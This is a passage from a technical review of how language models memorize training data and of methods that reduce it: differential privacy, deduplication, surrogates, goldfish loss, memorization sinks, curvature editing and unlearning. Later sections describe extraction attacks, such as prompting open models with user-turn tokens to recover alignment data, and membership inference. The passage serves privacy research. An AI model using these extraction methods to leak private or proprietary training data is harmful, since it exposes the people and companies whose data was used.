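Fine-tuning with DP does not remove what the model retained from pre-training, which is why Google trained VaultGemma with DP from the start. To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million training passages, prompted the model with 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They counted both exact matches and near-matches that differed by up to 10%. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but they detected some in every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison.

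This result is consistent with the guarantee, but the guarantee may not be the only reason for it. Licences and other boilerplate occur in many sequences, so DP doesn't stop a model from learning them, and a strong model would probably complete a few. VaultGemma is weak for its size, so it is less likely to get 50 tokens in a row right for any reason.

The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, trained without DP, and with the largest GPT-2 from 2019. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

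| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions with open answers) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |

VaultGemma did worst on trivia relative to Gemma 3, scoring about 28% as high, as one would expect if DP mainly removes particular facts. The other tests are multiple choice, so the losses there are larger than they look. Random guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag, which puts VaultGemma 14 points above chance and Gemma 3 36 points above it. The HellaSwag task is to choose a sensible continuation, which depends more on general patterns than on any one document, so the noise harmed the learning of form too. GPT-2 beat VaultGemma on HellaSwag, though it did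 worse on trivia. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### Why private models stay small

DP changes how a developer should use computing power. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They found that the loss depends mainly on model size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. Larger batches dilute the noise, so training a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual makes better use of the same computing power. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters under DP and about 10 billion without it.

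A common rule for training without DP is to use 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter for values of ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma's batches add up to 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per parameter, which is within this range.

More computing power also stops helping at some point unless the developer has more data or accepts a larger ε. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, a model of 114 million parameters achieved nearly the best possible loss with about 10²⁰ operations. To train a billion-parameter model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Even at an ε of 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at an ε of 1 than it does without DP.

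In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) attribute part of the difficulty with larger models to noise spreading over every direction in a layer's parameters, while the useful gradient is concentrated in a few. Under the usual rules for adapting training to a wider model, the useful part of each update shrinks with the square root of the width, so it is half as large in a layer four times as wide. They derived corrected rules that let developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. They tested these rules on models up to GPT-2.

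VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released language model pre-trained entirely with DP. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes Google's software for DP training. It reports that Google has used thousands of machines to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, but its example of pre-training is VaultGemma.

### Fluent articles with false facts

A model that learns the form of a text without its facts may write convincing falsehoods. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 2020. They fine-tuned it on later Wikipedia articles, 124 about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 others. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. The model then wrote articles from their titles alone. Another language model split each result into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average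 percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Older Wikipedia articles only, without DP | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| New articles included, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| New articles included, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| New articles included, without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DP increases false statements. It does so compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although the difference at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles. But the model in the second row, which had been trained to write encyclopedia articles but not trained on the new ones, was about as accurate as the DP models. This suggests that DP fine-tuning kept the model from learning most of what the new articles said, rather than making it less truthful than it would have been without them. DP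 fine-tuning also left the model's knowledge of older topics intact.

Five computer science students checked a sample of the AI articles by hand. Among the better articles, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model trained at an ε of 16.

The false claims were often consistent with one another. AlphaEvolve is an AI system from Google DeepMind that designs algorithms. The model trained with an ε of 16 described it as a first-person shooter with missions, weapons and two types of enemies. The model trained without DP was also wrong, but closer: it described software for generating molecular structures. The DP models tended to repeat the same false claims across several attempts, so asking again would not reliably expose the error.

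A developer who watches only the loss could miss this problem. On many science topics, the DP model made more false claims than the ordinary model despite having lower perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most tokens in an article belong to its grammar and conventions, so a model can predict the article well on average without getting its facts right.

Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to the DP models' flatter probabilities, which are spread over more possible next tokens, and more so at a smaller ε. Raising the randomness of sampling also flattens the probabilities but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. On the new articles, DP training changed the order as well, so wrong tokens could become more probable than right ones. A simple model that only counts which word follows which also generated more false statements as the researchers added more noise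 to its counts. Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, miscalibration can in principle reduce invention, but only if it favours true statements, which random noise doesn't do.

They also compared VaultGemma with models trained without DP, using the same test.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
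| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma was no more accurate on the science articles than GPT-2 XL, which predates all of those articles. It did much better on AI, perhaps because many web pages discuss well-known AI products. No ordinary model matches VaultGemma exactly. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data but has about twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 1B is the right size but was trained on different data. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences other than differential privacy.

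### How often a model must see a fact

To find out how much repetition DP training requires, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. The facts were in groups of five, and those in each group appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass for 15 passes. They counted a group as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least one half.

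Without DP, the pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass and 900 in all. The threshold at an ε of 1,311 is unclear because the paper gives it as both 7 and 30. A GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed 30 appearances at an ε of 1,311 and learned nothing under any stronger privacy guarantee.

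These thresholds probably don't carry over to large training runs. DP training depends on large datasets and batches, but the frequencies imply that each pass here had only 580 sentences, in batches of 64. In VaultGemma's training, a fact that occurred in the same share of the data would have appeared in tens of thousands of sequences per batch, and less noise would have been added to the summed gradients than in the strictest of these tests. The experiment shows that DP training can keep a model from learning a repeated fact even when the formal guarantee allows the model to learn it. Noor and colleagues found the same for repeated phone numbers, where this is the desired result.

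### Is this form without content?

For a secret that occurs in one sequence, training with differential privacy comes closer than ordinary training to teaching a model the form of data without the data itself. The limit on retention is proven, and the models can still write articles, list personal data and answer some questions. But the separation is imperfect, since VaultGemma also did worse on tests of general language skill. Protection also depends on how often information occurs, not how sensitive it is. The algorithm treats a private diagnosis and the founding date of a small museum alike if each occurs once, and a model can retain both the format of a key and the key itself if developers have copied it into a thousand files.

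A developer can partly control how often information appears in the training data by removing duplicates of sensitive text and adding documents about the facts the model should learn. Ramesh and colleagues built their AI dataset around overlapping topics so that several articles would mention the same product. Even so, most of the new facts were lost at an ε of 8 or 16.

A model trained this way has learned what a confident answer looks like but lacks many of the facts to put in it. That is the aim for phone numbers, although an invented number may belong to a stranger. In a summary of a patient's hospital stay, an invented detail could be more dangerous than a missing one. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure might reduce this risk, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test that and don't expect it to remove the risk entirely.

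## Methods that try to remove content and keep form

Differential privacy treats every example alike, so the model also loses facts and skills that its developer wants. Other methods more narrowly target repeated passages, personal details or the parameters that store them. If form and content can be separated, such a method should stop the model from predicting particular strings without making it worse at predicting unseen text of the same kind.

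### Removing repeated copies

Repetition makes a secret easier to extract, so the simplest remedy is *deduplication*, which means deleting all but one copy of a repeated passage before training. The model still learns the form from the remaining copy. *Merlin* (2026) reports that Katherine Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorization about tenfold in 2022 by deleting exact repeats.

Near-copies matter almost as much as exact copies. *Merlin* also cites a 2024 study by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which a near-copy added about 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact one. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* counts two sequences as near-copies if their sets of five-token runs overlap by at least 80%. In its tests, features based on copy counts best predicted what Pythia-1.4B had memorized from a set of chatbot conversations, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is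 guessing, compared with 0.79 for the model's loss.

This kind of search can miss a repeated key. Two 500-token configuration files that have only a 30-token key in common share about 3% of their five-token runs. The software would keep both files, along with a thousand others containing the same key.

Deduplication hasn't stopped memorization from growing. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that the total number of memorized sequences is still rising because advances in model design and training have outweighed the effect of cleaner data. In most of the model families, larger models memorized proportionally more ordinary prose, where personal stories tend to appear, and less code.

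### Placeholders and surrogates

A developer who knows which details are sensitive can replace them with placeholders or with *surrogates*, which are realistic invented values. Here is an invented hospital record with each kind of replacement.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller, born 14 March 1961, record NG-48213-K, came to Northgate Hospital on 2 May after a fall in her workshop. She is the town's only harpsichord maker. |
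| Placeholders | NAME, born DATE, record ID, came to HOSPITAL on DATE after a fall in her workshop. She is the town's only harpsichord maker. |
| Surrogates | Helen Brandt, born 2 September 1958, record EF-70956-T, came to Eastfield Hospital on 19 June after a fall in her workshop. She is the town's only harpsichord maker. |

A model trained on the placeholders learns where a record number belongs but not what one looks like. The surrogates also teach the format, and if the model memorizes the whole record, the number it reveals is invented. But the surrogates have to be consistent with each other. In this example, the letters NG stand for Northgate, so software that changed the hospital's name but kept the letters would reveal the real hospital and teach the model a false link between names and letters.

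Surrogates also hide the software's mistakes. If the software misses one real name in a thousand records, a reader can spot it among placeholders but not among invented names. The model may retain the name in either case.

Replacing personal data seems to have little effect on a model's performance. In *KLUE*, a set of Korean language tests, Park, Han and colleagues (2021) replaced personal information in their pre-training text and saw minimal loss of performance. This is good evidence that the models still learned the form of the text, but the tests measure understanding of Korean, not how much personal content the models kept.

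Both altered versions of the record still identify Maria Keller to anyone in her town, because they mention the harpsichords. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) call such a detail an indirect identifier and argue that replacing names and numbers is not enough to make data anonymous. Software that recognizes names can't find these details, since almost any word can identify somebody in some collection of records. Boutet and his colleagues therefore list every word that occurs in only one patient's records.

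One study uses models that learn by filling in hidden words. The training software never hides words on a list of identifiers, so the model never has to predict them, but they stay in the text as context for other words. The study reports that this improves privacy while keeping the models useful, and that protecting only the direct identifiers left the models at risk of memorizing the indirect ones. Identifiers repeated most often in the training data leaked the most.

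In their example of an indirect identifier, "vertebra" goes on the list if only one patient's records mention it, although it is ordinary medical vocabulary. A word that occurs once in a small collection may be part of the form of a larger one, and the software can't determine this from the small collection alone. If two patients share an identifying word, it stays off the list and neither patient is protected, unless the developer raises the threshold.

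### Synthetic records from a private model

A developer can also train a generator on the original records with DP-SGD, have it write synthetic records, and train the final model only on those. The generator's privacy guarantee covers anything made from its output, so it limits an attacker's chance of naming a patient's phone number, even if the attacker reads a million synthetic records.

The experiment by Lukas and colleagues also tests such text for leaks, because they searched the unprompted output of their differentially private (DP) models for personal data. Some personal data still leaked, but only items that appeared more than once in the training data, and the models may have produced some of those by chance.

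The guarantee doesn't cover anything the generator retained from earlier training without DP. Like the articles that Ramesh and colleagues collected, synthetic records may contain false facts. If the generator pairs a drug with a dose that no doctor would prescribe, the final model may learn that pairing as if it were medical knowledge.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) change the training loss rather than the text. Their *goldfish loss* leaves out about one token in every k, typically one in four. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them.

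For example, the software might skip the fourth and seventh digits in "The door code is 73914628", where each digit is one token. After many repetitions, the model predicts 7, 3 and 9 with near certainty, but has only about a one in ten chance of getting the fourth digit right. If it does, it continues with 4 and 6 and has the same chance with the seventh. A wrong digit produces a sequence that didn't appear in training, so the digits after it are likely to be wrong too. The model therefore writes out the whole code about once in 100 attempts, while a model trained in the ordinary way would do so almost every time.

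Skipped tokens in prose are easier to guess, but a long passage contains many of them. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model predicts each memorized token with probability 0.999 and each skipped one with probability 0.95. If training skips one token in three, the chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

The software has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears. If it chose at random each time, the model would eventually train on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore apply a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to the preceding 13 tokens to decide whether to skip the next one. Two copies of a news article on different websites then have the same gaps, except in the first few tokens after any difference.

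The harshest test in "Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" trained Llama 2 7B 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, the model memorized 84 of the articles word for word. With the goldfish loss, which skipped one token in four, it memorized none. The paper also reports a test of models with about a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When the loss skipped one token in three or four, the models' overlap with these passages was mostly in the same range as that of a model that had never seen them.

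The model's scores on standard tests of general ability hardly changed, but it needed about a third more text to reach the same loss because it learned nothing from a quarter of the tokens.

Later work extended the result to larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a conventionally trained model with 8 billion parameters reproduced most test passages almost completely after 128 exposures. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 on the same overlap scale, where 1 is a perfect match, although the software skipped only 2% of tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used the goldfish loss to continue training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages, and exact matches fell to about the level of unseen pages. They rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorized the skipped tokens during its original training.

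But most of the content stays in the model. The model trains on three quarters of the tokens, so it can retain about three quarters of the bits. Hans and colleagues measured how closely the models' continuations of the 100 articles matched the originals in meaning. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not seen the articles. They conclude that the goldfish model can still leak paraphrases.

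Membership inference also still worked on the billion-parameter models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack based on loss alone identified 8% of the repeated passages, down from 98%. A better attack, which also accounts for how easily a file compressor shrinks each passage, identified 88.5%.

Randomly corrupting the training text is loosely related to this method. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, studied models that train repeatedly on scarce data until their loss on unseen text starts to rise. In the cases where replacing some input tokens at random helped, it cut the part of that rise due to memorization by about 60%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why a similar technique, masking, works. In its simplified mathematical setting, a model trained the ordinary way can rely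 almost entirely on details specific to each sequence, and masking pushes it towards the features that sequences share. Both studies measure how well a model predicts new text, which can improve even if the model retains a particular key.

### A short secret in many places

The goldfish loss protects short secrets less well. If it skips two or three digits of a ten-digit phone number, an attacker has only 100 or 1,000 candidates to try.

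The protection is weaker still when the same text appears in different contexts. Whether the software skips a digit depends on the 13 tokens before it, and for a phone number these always include some of the surrounding text. The software may skip the second and seventh digits in an email signature and the fifth on a web page. The table gives the chance that every digit counts towards the loss in at least one context, if each digit is a token and the software skips one in four.

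| Different contexts | Chance that no digit stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 99% |

The model may not memorize a digit that counts toward the loss only once. But as the number of contexts grows, each digit counts in about three quarters of them, so the model trains on it nearly as much as in ordinary training. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for near-copies with different gaps.

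A Google API key is better protected because it is longer. From about the key's fourteenth token onwards, the 13 tokens before each token are all part of the key, so the same tokens are hidden in every file that contains it. About four of the last 17 tokens stay hidden. That leaves about 30 bits to guess, so a single guess has about a one in a billion chance of being right. Fewer than 1% of keys would have none of those 17 tokens hidden.

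Using fewer preceding tokens to choose which tokens to skip in training would protect shorter secrets, but the model would learn less about form. Hans and colleagues point out that with seven preceding tokens, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power". A developer who knows where a secret is can skip all of it, as Boutet and colleagues do with identifiers. The model then learns nothing about the format from that example, so replacing the secret with a surrogate is better if the format matters.

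### Neurons set aside for repeated text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, let the model memorize text but try to control which neurons (the units inside a network's layers) store it. They first tried a strict division, in which repeated text could change only one set of neurons and all other text could change only the rest. The model learned more slowly because the repeated text did not train most of its neurons. Removing the memorizing neurons also made the model worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

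Their *memorization sinks* avoid both problems. In the main small-scale version, 70% of the neurons in certain layers are active for all text. The other 30% form a pool, and each document activates a fixed selection of them, determined by its ID number. Training on other text keeps overwriting what the model has memorized about a document, and the model relearns it at the next copy. Pool neurons are active for fewer documents, so the details they store are overwritten less. This leaves less for the shared neurons to learn from each further copy. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

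Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with a small set of repeated children's stories. After they deleted the pool, the gap in loss between the repeated stories and unseen ones was at least 50% smaller than after ordinary training. The models predicted unseen stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated stories. The smaller model predicted them better than a model trained on deduplicated data, so it had learned something about stories in general from the repeats that it would have missed with deduplication.

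This is direct evidence that a model can learn form from repeated text and later lose some of the content. However, up to half of the gap remained, and Ghosal and colleagues leave tests against determined attempts to extract the content to future work.

The method also depends on recognizing copies. It tolerated wrong identifying numbers for 10% of the repeats but worked much less well at 50%. If a key were pasted into a thousand different files, each copy would have a different number, and the shared neurons would be trained on the key every time. Deduplication would fail on this key for the same reason, and the goldfish loss would partly fail.

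### Cutting out rarely used directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to edit a trained model without a list of what to forget. The method uses *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises after a small change to the parameters in a given direction. A change that disrupts one memorized passage raises the loss steeply on that passage but barely affects other text, so that direction looks almost flat when its curvature is averaged over millions of tokens. A direction that the model uses for grammar affects the loss a little on nearly every text, so its curvature remains after averaging.

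One method estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B. The test prompted the model with 64 tokens from passages it had memorized and compared the next 48 with the original text. Exact recall fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell to 16.1%. An earlier method, which needs examples of memorized text to train on, did almost as well on the passages, but the model still recalled 60% of the quotations.

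The edit made ordinary text harder to predict by about a quarter of a bit per token. Its effects on other abilities varied widely.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model's reasoning was identical to the original model's until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On factual recall, accuracy fell most for the rarest kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for common kinds, such as a country's largest city.

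The edit separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, rather than form from content. It made the model worse at addition, which is a rule that holds for all numbers, but well-known facts, which are content, survived. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized its sums or whether exact calculation needs specialized directions that few other texts use. Losing rare facts is partly good for privacy, since a private person's address is a rare fact. But the edit, like differential privacy, doesn't distinguish sensitive rare facts from other rare facts.

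Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on small image classifiers. To control what the network had to memorize, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training set. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, the network recognized real pictures almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. They found no such separation in the last layer.

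In another experiment, they gave 10% of the real pictures wrong labels. Across the whole network, the separation appeared when they measured curvature on only the correctly labelled pictures, but broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. A developer may therefore need to know which data are clean for the method to work well. The method also can't delete one chosen item, so Bernstein and colleagues say it is not a form of unlearning.

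### Does memorized text have its own place in the network?

These edits suggest that memorized text occupies parameters that a model can largely do without. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They trained pairs of Pythia models on the same text, but also trained one model in each pair repeatedly on new sequences until it could recite parts of them. The other model could already predict about a quarter of the recited tokens from what it had learned about the language in general.

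They then copied internal signals from the model that had memorized the text into the one that hadn't. This often made the second model produce the next memorized token, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of these successes still occurred when the second model used its own components for that layer. A model therefore seems to recite a text by combining a few stored details with ordinary language skill that fills in the rest.

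They also showed that a removal method can easily seem to work when it hasn't. They applied three existing methods to passages that a small GPT-Neo model had memorized, then shifted the start or end of the prompt, or swapped single words for similar ones. For two of the methods, the share of passages the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. The third was more robust to these changes but often made the model write repetitive nonsense.

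Part of the disagreement is about the kind of text being removed. Ghosal and colleagues compared two small models. One had trained on 100 ordinary children's stories 128 times, and the other had trained equally often on strings of random tokens attached to stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched them off. One technique removed the random strings very effectively with little damage to the model, but it worked poorly on the stories. They also proved, for a simplified network, that training tends to store natural text using the same features the network uses for general language.

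A credential such as a random key should therefore be easier to remove cleanly than a paragraph about someone's illness. But memorization of random text isn't wholly separate from a model's general abilities either. Huang, Yang and Potts tested some texts with their tokens shuffled, and models at later stages of training memorized longer stretches of those too.

The two sets of results are compatible, and the claims also differ in strength. Huang, Yang and Potts doubt that anyone can remove verbatim text without making the model worse. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories fully, and their edit made the model worse at facts, arithmetic and general prediction. When they shifted the prompts in the same way, the average length of exact recall doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. That is still short, so their edit held up better than two of the three older methods.

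*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) traced which parameters of the Pythia models contributed most to memorizing 64 sequences. The contributions were spread throughout the network but peaked in the lower layers. Yet setting a tiny fraction of the parameters to zero ended nearly all exact recall of those sequences and changed the loss on other text only modestly. In models of up to a billion parameters, changing a single attention head (a component that passes information between positions in the text) was enough to do this.

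This doesn't necessarily mean the text was stored there. If many memorized passages depend on one shared step for retrieval, breaking that step stops recall but leaves the stored details in place. Chen and colleagues found some support for this explanation, as a small group of attention heads mattered for reciting most kinds of text. Eichin and colleagues also judged success by exact recall, the measure that gave misleading results in earlier work. They say the effects on robustness remain unclear.

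*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that a model can keep traces of memorized text that such a measure does not detect. The study used nine memorized passages in a small model and a probe, a simple classifier that detects memorized text from the model's internal activity. An established editing method made recall about 10,000 times less likely, but the probe worked exactly as well as before. In another test, the researchers retrained the model to imitate one that had never seen the passages. The probability of the memorized text fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, close to the clean model's 0.000007. Only about 2 bits remained by that measure, yet at one depth in the network the probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.59 for the clean model. A trace like this may show that a text was in the training data without letting anyone recover the text.

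Some methods look for retained content without trying to remove it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* compares a model's predictions, token by token, with those of a reference model that has had less exposure to the same text. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a similarly high probability because it is part of the form. If only the first model has retained the number, it gives the digits a much higher probability than the reference model does. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of tokens with the largest advantage accounted for between 30% and 89% of the first model's total advantage over the reference model.

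A filter based on this difference monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and corrects that activity only when a memorized token seems likely. The filter suppressed recall about as well as strong alternatives, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. It can protect a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it doesn't change the parameters, so anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

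## Sensitive data in alignment and safety training

After training a language model on general text, developers train it further on smaller, curated collections that shape its behaviour. This *alignment data* includes example answers, worked maths problems, rated conversations and requests the model should refuse. Some of it contains personal details, but much of it is sensitive for other reasons. The format of a phone number is harmless and the digits are private, but the format of a company's training examples may be the valuable part. Ideally, the model should learn neither the questions in a safety test nor their style.

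| Data | What the model should learn | What it should not keep or reveal | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's training examples | The skill or behaviour | The examples and their templates | Extraction from open models |
| A company's code | How to program | What particular functions do | Tests on four open models |
| A document describing a model's character | The behaviour it describes | The wording, if it is confidential | One confirmed case |
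| Private conversations | What people ask and what helps them | Who the users are and what they disclosed | Little; mostly extrapolated from personal data |
| Safety tests | Nothing | The questions, the answers and the style of the test | Experiments with tests of ability |
| Hazardous material | Background science, and how to recognize a dangerous request | Facts that would help someone cause harm | Experiments with harmless stand-ins |

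### Training examples whose pattern is the secret

A company may spend heavily on deciding how to phrase practice questions and lay out the reasoning in the answers. A competitor who obtained those patterns would gain much of the benefit, even without an exact copy of any question or answer. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested whether such patterns could be recovered from a model.

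Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public. Chat models use special tokens to mark whose turn it is, which typically appear only in the later stages of training. The researchers prompted the model with only the tokens that open a user's turn, so it had to write the user's question itself. They collected a million outputs and searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each.

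The researchers measured how close two texts were using string comparison and embeddings. String comparison counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1. After reading pairs at various scores, the researchers counted an output as memorized if its embedding score was at least 0.95. String comparison, with a threshold of 0.9, found almost no memorization. By their conservative estimate, it missed at least nine tenths of what the embeddings found.

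In one of the extra matches, the model wrote a multiple-choice question about (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 that also occurs in the training data, with the same answer and working but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.99 on meaning and only 0.70 on spelling, and most people would call it a copy. In another, the model wrote a set of equations to solve. It shared odd phrases with the training text, such as "Teacher asked me this", but every equation was different. That pair scored 0.95. The model reproduced only the form of the exercise, so this match is a false alarm if the exercise is the secret, but a leak if the template is.

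Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples that another model had filtered and processed. The table compares the resulting model with OLMo 2 7B fine-tuned on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
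| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data therefore had most of the value of the original, except for instruction following. The attack requires control over the special tokens, which people who download a model have but users of a hosted chatbot normally don't.

### Copies, or new examples in the same style?

A model trained on 939,000 exercises learns what such exercises look like, so even the new ones it writes will resemble some of those it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues expected this but judged the outputs to be far closer to the training data than it would explain. They report no comparison with similar examples that the model never saw, so the size of the excess resemblance is unknown.

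The baseline could be high. When they prompted the model with only the token that starts any text, its outputs had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 when the prompt also opened a user's turn. A score near 0.85 means little, since one pair with such a score consists of two unrelated word problems that both mention a professor. Scores above 0.95 are better evidence, but a close match by chance is more likely in a larger collection. A high score also doesn't guarantee that two problems are equivalent. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used a different embedding model to compare training data with programming tests, and found that only 60% to 85% of pairs scoring above 0.8 were duplicates in substance.

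The retraining experiment can't settle this either, because new questions in the same style would also be good training material. Xu and colleagues had proposed the same kind of prompt in 2024 as a way to produce synthetic data.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It reproduced some training questions word for word, including a long polynomial division, and these outputs are harder to explain as new. The probability of some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it, a millionfold increase, or about 20 bits. But part of that increase may come from learning how such questions are usually phrased, in which case unseen questions would have become more probable too.

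A developer could test whether a model has copied its training examples by splitting the examples in half and training on only one half. A model that had learned only the general style would produce close matches to both halves equally often. If 6% of the tested model's outputs scored above 0.95 for similarity to the training half and 5% did for the other half, most of the apparent copying would be prediction from the general style.

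How to split the data depends on what the developer wants to protect. A random split would put variants of the same exercise in both halves, so a model that had memorized a template would match both, and the leak would look like prediction. To test for leaked templates, the developer has to keep all variants of a template in the same half. The template is then the item being tested for leakage, as a single phone number is in a privacy test.

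For a trade secret, the most useful baseline may be a competitor who knows every public dataset but not the company's. Anything that would still surprise that competitor counts as content, even if a thousand of the company's examples share it. By this standard, a model that writes new questions in a secret style has still leaked the secret. Barbero and colleagues found that an outsider can obtain useful substitutes for alignment data, but they didn't test how many of those substitutes were training examples the model had retained.

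Their results raise a further puzzle, because fine-tuning usually counts only the answer towards the loss, yet the models recited questions. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Let g_A be the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log-probability of the answer given the question, and g_Q the same for the question alone. A training step of size η along g_A then changes the log-probability of the question by about

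η × (g_A · g_Q)

If the two directions partly agree, the product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more probable. Earlier exposure to similar questions may also contribute, since examples that resembled pre-training data were more likely to be reproduced. Leaving a user's message out of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model retains none of it. Random details seem to be safer than ordinary wording, as Schwarzschild's team found that the model retained almost nothing of codes it could copy from the prompt.

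### Code that behaves the same but reads differently

A company's code may contain valuable rules, such as how to rank products or price a delivery. A model trained on the code could reveal those rules in new code that shares almost no lines with the original. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) looked for such cases by running the code.

They collected functions from public training data and kept those that another model judged to contain meaningful logic. They then prompted the model under test with a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten varied inputs. A function counted as *functionally memorized* if three conditions held:

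- **Same behaviour:** the two versions gave identical results on at least 80% of the inputs.
- **Different text:** their wording overlapped too little to count as a near-copy.
- **No match from a reference model:** a similar model without the same exposure to the data failed to produce equivalent code.

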